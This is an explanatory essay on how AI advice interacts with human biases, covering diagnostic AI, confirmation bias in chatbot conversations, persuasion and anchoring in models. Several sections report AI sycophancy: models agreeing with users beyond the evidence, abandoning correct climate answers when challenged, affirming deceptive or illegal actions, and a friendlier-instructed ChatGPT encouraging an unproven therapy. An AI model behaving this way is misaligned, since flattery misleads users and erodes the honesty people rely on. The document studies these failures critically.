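Deferring to a bad AI does far more harm than resisting a good one. Asking physicians for their own estimate before they see the AI's is therefore most valuable while nobody knows how accurate the system is on local cases. Once a hospital has measured that accuracy, software could combine the two estimates by formula, so that physicians would not have to decide how far to adjust their own.

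Early answers may not stay independent, though. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people in the UK to decide from vague symptoms whether patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. They told participants that colds were extremely common and that dengue was very rare in Europe. Participants gave an answer, saw an AI's diagnosis and could then change their mind. Each person judged 60 cases with an AI trained on equal numbers of each disease and 60 with one trained mostly on dengue cases.

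People initially chose influenza about as often as a cold, but dengue less often. Von Felten and colleagues interpreted this as partial base-rate neglect. After seeing advice from the dengue-heavy AI, people chose dengue more often. As they worked through the cases, the answers they gave before seeing the advice also shifted towards dengue. With the other AI, answers shifted from dengue and influenza towards colds.

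People apparently learnt to distrust the dengue-heavy AI's advice while still picking up its tendency to diagnose dengue. When their own answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they accepted its advice only 12% of the time, compared with 55% for the other AI.

The sample was small, and von Felten and colleagues added the analysis of changes over time after preregistering the study. It is also unclear why the more even-handed AI brought people closer to the true base rates, since it was trained on equal numbers of dengue and cold cases and did not reflect those rates itself. If the drift is real, asking people to answer first protects them from the AI's advice on the current patient, but its advice on earlier patients still influences them. A clinic that recorded those first answers could at least look for the drift, such as by checking whether its staff had begun to suspect dengue more often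 when there was no outbreak.

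## Chatbots that agree or argue back

A diagnostic program gives its answer and stops, but a chatbot lets people reply, rephrase the question and ask for more. The beliefs people express in each message can influence the next answer. A conversation can therefore reinforce confirmation bias, although it can also supply counter-arguments that address a person's own reasons.

### How a conversation narrows

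Lopez‐Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence–mediated confirmation bias in health information seeking*, identified three points at which a conversation about health can reinforce a belief. People word their questions to reflect what they already think, they prefer content that agrees with it, and they challenge or dismiss content that doesn't. With a chatbot, each step can lead to the next:

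- Someone who is afraid of chemotherapy asks whether it is dangerous.
- The chatbot answers that question, so most of its reply is about dangers.
- The person takes in the dangers and skips the sentence about survival rates.
- The person asks for gentler alternatives, and the next reply takes it for granted that they need one.

A leading question also skews an ordinary search engine's results, but those results are pages written for other readers. A chatbot writes new text for one user and can adapt it to that user's fears and tone.

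Lopez‐Lopez and colleagues illustrated this with a hypothetical patient who called conventional treatment "poison" and was interested in "quantum therapy". The standard version of ChatGPT pointed out that the therapy lacked scientific support and suggested ways to check it. A version instructed to be friendlier and more engaging encouraged the patient without questioning the therapy. The researchers wrote the patient's lines themselves, so this is a demonstration and not an experiment on people. It shows that a small change in a chatbot's instructions can weaken a safeguard, but not how often this happens or whether a real patient would be persuaded.

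### Searching by conversation

Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, tested the first step of the loop on people. They asked 115 Americans to research a disputed policy, such as cancelling student debt, and write a short essay about it. Forty used an ordinary search engine and 75 used a chatbot based on GPT-4, which gave references to about half of its users. Both tools drew on the same balanced collection of 47 documents.

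The researchers classified each query as leaning towards the person's own view, against it or neither way. With the search engine, the share of queries leaning towards the person's view was about 1 percentage point higher than the share leaning against it. With the chatbots, it was 15 or 16 points higher. People asked about three and a half questions each, so the chatbot gap amounts to roughly one extra question favouring the person's own view for every two people. References made no difference.

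Once people had their results, they seem to have favoured their own side about equally with either tool. Search-engine users gave 58% of their partisan clicks to articles on their own side, and chatbot users spent 60% of their reading time for partisan replies on those that agreed with them. Clicks and reading time are not strictly comparable, but the chatbot apparently mainly affected what people asked.

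The effect on their beliefs is less clear. People's views on the policy hardly changed with either tool, and their essays were equally one-sided with both tools. Afterwards, everyone rated their agreement with two new articles, one from each side, on a five-point scale. Chatbot users rated the article on their own side 1.8 to 1.9 points higher than the other, while the difference for search-engine users was 0.8 points. Sharma and colleagues counted this as polarisation, but there was none in a comparison of people's views before and after the search.

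In a second experiment, the researchers recruited 148 more people and gave them a chatbot that either agreed or disagreed with their view. The neutral group in the table consists of the chatbot users from the first experiment, so they did not assign people to all three groups at the same time.

| Outcome | Agreeing chatbot | Neutral chatbot | Opposing chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean of questions towards own view | 43% | 16% | 12% |
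| Lean of essay towards own view | 52% | 35% | 16% |
| Movement further towards own side (six-point scale) | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.08 |

The agreeing chatbot made people's questions much more one-sided. One user wrote, "Yeah, give me that information please", and asked for arguments in favour of sanctuary cities, which limit their cooperation with immigration authorities. The wording suggests the user was replying to an offer, so the chatbot may have prompted some of the one-sided questions. Users rated the agreeing chatbot as hardly more biased than the neutral one, but they noticed the bias of the opposing one.

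The opposing chatbot made essays more balanced but did not significantly change people's questions or views. The essays may have been more balanced only because people wrote down what they had just read. A company trying to reduce confirmation bias could not rely on a chatbot that only takes the other side.

A conversation can also narrow people's choices when they have no belief to defend. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) compared a chatbot, filters and a combination of the two for choosing live events. People browsing with no particular event in mind valued their choices less with the chatbot alone, because it never listed the kinds of event available. Those who had both tools did about as well as those with filters. A chatbot for medical or political questions could show the main positions or options before the user types anything, though this experiment did not test that.

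### How often chatbots agree

The loop is stronger if the chatbot is sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with its user more than the evidence supports. In an early test for *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers* (2024), Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues gave five chatbots 333 opinions adapted from tweets about climate change, abortion, feminism and atheism. On average, the chatbots agreed about three times as often as they disagreed, and the ratio ranged from 1.6 to 6.2. But agreeing that climate change is a serious problem is not necessarily sycophantic. A stricter test would give each chatbot pairs of opposite opinions and count how often it agreed with both.

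Newer models still adapt their answers to the user. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026) found that models' answers about the environment shifted to match a user's stated political ideology. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with people and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often, even when the actions involved deception or broke the law. This figure is relative, so if people affirmed 40 actions out of 100, the models would affirm about 60.

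Other tests measure whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by UNESCO and University College London. Researchers challenged correct answers about the climate from 15 models, and all 15 abandoned a significant share of these answers, mostly at the first objection. The report does not give separate results for each model in this test.

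Illingworth then tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with three false claims about the climate and three kinds of pressure, in 27 conversations. Only ChatGPT stopped correcting a claim, which it did when Illingworth posed as a scientist. So few conversations can't reliably show how often each product gives in, but the result suggests that users of different products may have quite different experiences.

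Politeness can make sycophancy look worse than it is, because a reply can praise an objection and still reject it. Heterodox Academy's *Could Artificial Intelligence undermine constructive disagreement?* reports that some models flattered users in about 10% of their replies to an objection and others in more than 50%, and that newer models such as GPT-4.1 tended to flatter more than older ones such as GPT-3.5. A model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score in a test like UNESCO's, but it would never correct its own mistakes. A fair test needs to include good objections to wrong answers as well as bad objections to right ones.

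No ordinary users took part in these measurements of the models. A calculation helps to show what sycophancy could cost them. Suppose a chatbot agrees with 90% of the correct claims that users make and 60% of the incorrect ones, and a user's claim is as likely to be right as wrong:

- If the chatbot agrees: 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, so the odds are 1.5 to 1 that the user is right
- If the chatbot disagrees: 0.4 ÷ 0.1 = 4, so the odds are 4 to 1 that the user is wrong

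Agreement from this chatbot should raise the user's confidence only from 50% to 60%, while disagreement should lower it to 20%. A user who welcomes agreement and dismisses disagreement therefore ignores the more informative replies. Rephrasing the question adds little information, because the second reply will probably have the same tendency as the first.

### People who hear that they are right

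Cheng and colleagues also ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in total. A single conversation with a sycophantic AI about a personal conflict made people less willing to take responsibility and repair the relationship. WRVO (2026), a public radio station, reported that these people were 25% more convinced they were right and 10% less willing to apologise or change their behaviour than people who had used an AI that did not affirm them. Part of this gap could come from the non-affirming AI making people doubt themselves, just as the gap between estimates made after high and low anchors combines the effects of both anchors.

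These conflicts rarely have an agreed right answer, so the experiments cannot show that people's judgements became less accurate. But people had learnt nothing new about the other person's side, so their extra confidence is hard to justify.

According to The Decoder, giving the chatbot a neutral, machine-like tone had no significant effect on how people judged their own fault, and knowing that the reply came from an AI did not protect them either. Stanford (2026) reported that people still preferred the agreeable AI. A company that trains its chatbot on users' ratings therefore has a commercial reason to keep it agreeable.

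### Conversations that change minds

Chatbots can also weaken false beliefs. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes earlier research in which chatbots discussed a conspiracy theory with people who believed it. The chatbots tailored their arguments to that belief and made the believers meaningfully less certain of it. A follow-up found that this worked whether or not people recognised the chatbot as an AI.

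*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* tested the same approach on beliefs about health, using a chatbot labelled as an AI, one labelled as a human and a control group. The preprint's supplement compares the AI-labelled group with the control group (372 people across both). If the groups were equal in size, the test statistic corresponds to an effect size (d) of about 0.63 in favour of the chatbot. The control group matters because regression to the mean alone could make extreme beliefs look milder.

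Results on climate change are weaker. Scimex's *Can ChatGPT turn a climate change sceptic around?* summarises Australian research in which conversations with ChatGPT shifted some sceptics' views. The effects were small and inconsistent, and they tended to fade.

Chatbots may influence people partly because people argue with them less. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI tried to change people's minds while presenting itself as either an AI or a person. People who thought they were talking to an AI defended their views less, using fewer words such as "but" and "however", and were persuaded more. Tomaino's explanation is that people enjoy changing someone's mind but assume an AI's is fixed. Arguing makes people think of more reasons for their own view, so those who don't argue are easier to persuade.

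Three variations support this explanation. The AI's advantage shrank when people learnt that it could be persuaded, and again when they had the goal of persuading it. It disappeared when people read a message they couldn't answer.

If Tomaino is right, a chatbot that gives in easily could strengthen confirmation bias in two ways. It withdraws its correction, and users who learn that objecting works may object more often and, by arguing for their original view, become more convinced of it. None of these experiments tested that combination.

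Lower resistance also makes people more vulnerable to false claims. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports an experiment in which 477 people each asked a health chatbot a question and received wrong information, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy. People found the information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational.

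Some participants also saw a warning icon or a button for checking the evidence. The icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button, which nearly half did when they had the option. People who clicked may have been more suspicious to begin with. Because every answer was wrong, the experiment also could not show whether the button makes people distrust correct answers.

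### Why the results differ

The conspiracy dialogues changed people's views, but the opposing chatbot that Sharma and colleagues built barely did. Stronger commitment among Sharma's participants is unlikely to explain the difference, because people who believe a conspiracy theory are presumably at least as committed as people with an opinion on student debt.

A more plausible difference is how closely the arguments were tailored to each person. People researching an essay asked for information, and the opposing chatbot answered from documents on the other side, with no information about why they held their view. In the conspiracy dialogues, the chatbot was given the belief it had to address. A general article on vaccine safety may not mention the incident that worries a particular reader, but a chatbot can respond to it directly.

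The topic probably matters too. Whether a secret plot took place is a question of fact, but people can accept new facts about student debt without changing their minds about whether the government should cancel it, because that also depends on their values. In the experiments on capital punishment, evidence likewise shifted beliefs about deterrence more than attitudes to the punishment itself.

The choice of measure can also make the same change look large or small. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a belief switch, in which a person changes sides, from a belief shift, in which their conviction becomes stronger or weaker. Someone who goes from 90% to 60% sure of a conspiracy theory has not switched, even though their belief has shifted much further than that of someone who switches by going from 52% to 48%. The conspiracy research measured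 certainty, so it could detect changes in people who did not switch sides.

These studies differ in several ways at once, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters most. Persuasion is also a poor general measure of debiasing. Persuading people was an improvement in the conspiracy dialogues because their beliefs were false, but the health chatbot with the ginger claim was persuasive too.

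### A second AI that objects

Designers can automate the instruction to consider the opposite by using a separate chatbot as a critic, rather than relying on one chatbot to be both helpful and critical. In a multi-agent system, where several AI programs exchange messages, one program might propose a diagnosis while another looks for evidence against it. A group making a decision could also use a chatbot as a devil's advocate, to argue against whatever the group prefers.

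A devil's advocate that always objects is as uninformative as a flatterer that always agrees, because its verdict is the same whether the group is right or wrong. Only its arguments can help. A more selective challenger has a different problem. Suppose physicians diagnose 80 out of 100 cases correctly, and an AI objects to 70% of the wrong diagnoses and 20% of the right ones:

- Objections to wrong diagnoses: 0.7 × 20 = 14
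- Objections to right diagnoses: 0.2 × 80 = 16

More than half of the objections are mistaken, although the AI is much more likely to object to a wrong diagnosis than to a right one. If the physicians changed their diagnosis after every objection, they would abandon 16 correct diagnoses. Even if they corrected all 14 wrong ones, their total of correct diagnoses would fall from 80 to 78. An objection from this system is a good reason to recheck the evidence, but not to change the diagnosis automatically.

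Consulting several AI advisers can also make people overconfident. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people's confidence rose after they consulted panels of AI advisers, including panels designed to seem human. Higher confidence is reasonable if the advisers make independent mistakes. If each of three advisers is wrong 20% of the time on a yes-or-no question, all three will be wrong in only 0.8% of cases (0.2³). If they are copies of one model and make the same mistakes, all three will be wrong in 20% of cases, and their agreement adds no evidence. A challenger built on the same model as the program it checks may miss the same errors.

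Doctors may also have a reason to avoid a system that contradicts them in front of patients. Tutella (2026), in *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors*, reports an experiment in which 135 adults had a simulated online therapy session about everyday stress with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot that consulted an AI for a second opinion. When the AI agreed, people found the doctor's assessment more credible. When it disagreed, they thought the doctor lazier and the medical judgement less certain. The experiment measured impressions of the doctor, not whether the second opinion improved a diagnosis.

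### Biases in the models

A chatbot meant to correct a person's bias may have a similar bias itself. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, tested anchoring in Jev, a model that returns scores and probabilities, rather than text, for other software to use. They gave it a shoplifting case with an irrelevant sentence about the total of two dice, and asked for a prison term between 3 and 9 months. They collected 500 responses for each total from 2 to 12.

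An earlier experiment by Englich and colleagues had used dice to anchor people's sentencing decisions. The anchoring index makes the two results easier to compare, treating totals of 3 and 9 as months:

- People: (7.81 − 5.28) ÷ (9 − 3) ≈ 0.42
- Jev: (6.55 − 6.25) ÷ (9 − 3) ≈ 0.05

The dice did influence Jev, but by about an eighth as much. The method may understate the effect, because Jev's sentence was an average of all the possible terms, weighted by their probabilities. A model that spread its probabilities evenly would give 6 months whatever the dice showed, and Jev's confidence was never above 18%. The 500 repetitions make the estimate precise, but they all concern a single case.

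Jev's results on another task suggest that famous experiments can be misleading tests of AI. Jev had to judge whether a person was more likely to have a certain job, or to have that job and also belong to an activist group. The second can't be more likely than the first. Jev was right in all 500 responses to the well-known version of the problem and wrong in all 500 responses to an adapted version. Older anchoring questions could similarly make a model seem less biased than it is if its training data included them.

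Imperatrice and colleagues did not test for confirmation or availability bias. A sycophantic model that agrees with opposite views from different users reinforces their beliefs but has no consistent belief itself, so its behaviour differs from confirmation bias, although the two can look alike.

Status quo bias, a preference for existing arrangements over change, is a separate error that can have similar effects. The University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) describes a test of 11 models with nearly 55,000 prompts about climate-related choices. When asked whether to proceed with a plan, the models answered yes for 70% of plans already in place and 34% of new ones. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) adds that advice on recipes and home heating showed no clear bias, so the bias may be limited to certain kinds of question.

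A gap of 36 points is large when the trade-offs are the same, even though some preference for existing plans is sensible because change has downsides and an existing plan has proved possible. The wording of the question can also matter. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes models that favoured inaction in moral dilemmas and tended to answer "no", even when a logically equivalent question called for "yes".

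A chatbot's bias towards existing plans could reinforce the same bias in its user. A council that asks a chatbot whether to keep its current transport policy will probably be told yes, and may take the answer as independent support. Seth Wynes, one of the Waterloo researchers, suggested asking the chatbot to make the case for something new. The council could also describe both policies without saying which one it already has, so that the model can't favour the existing one.
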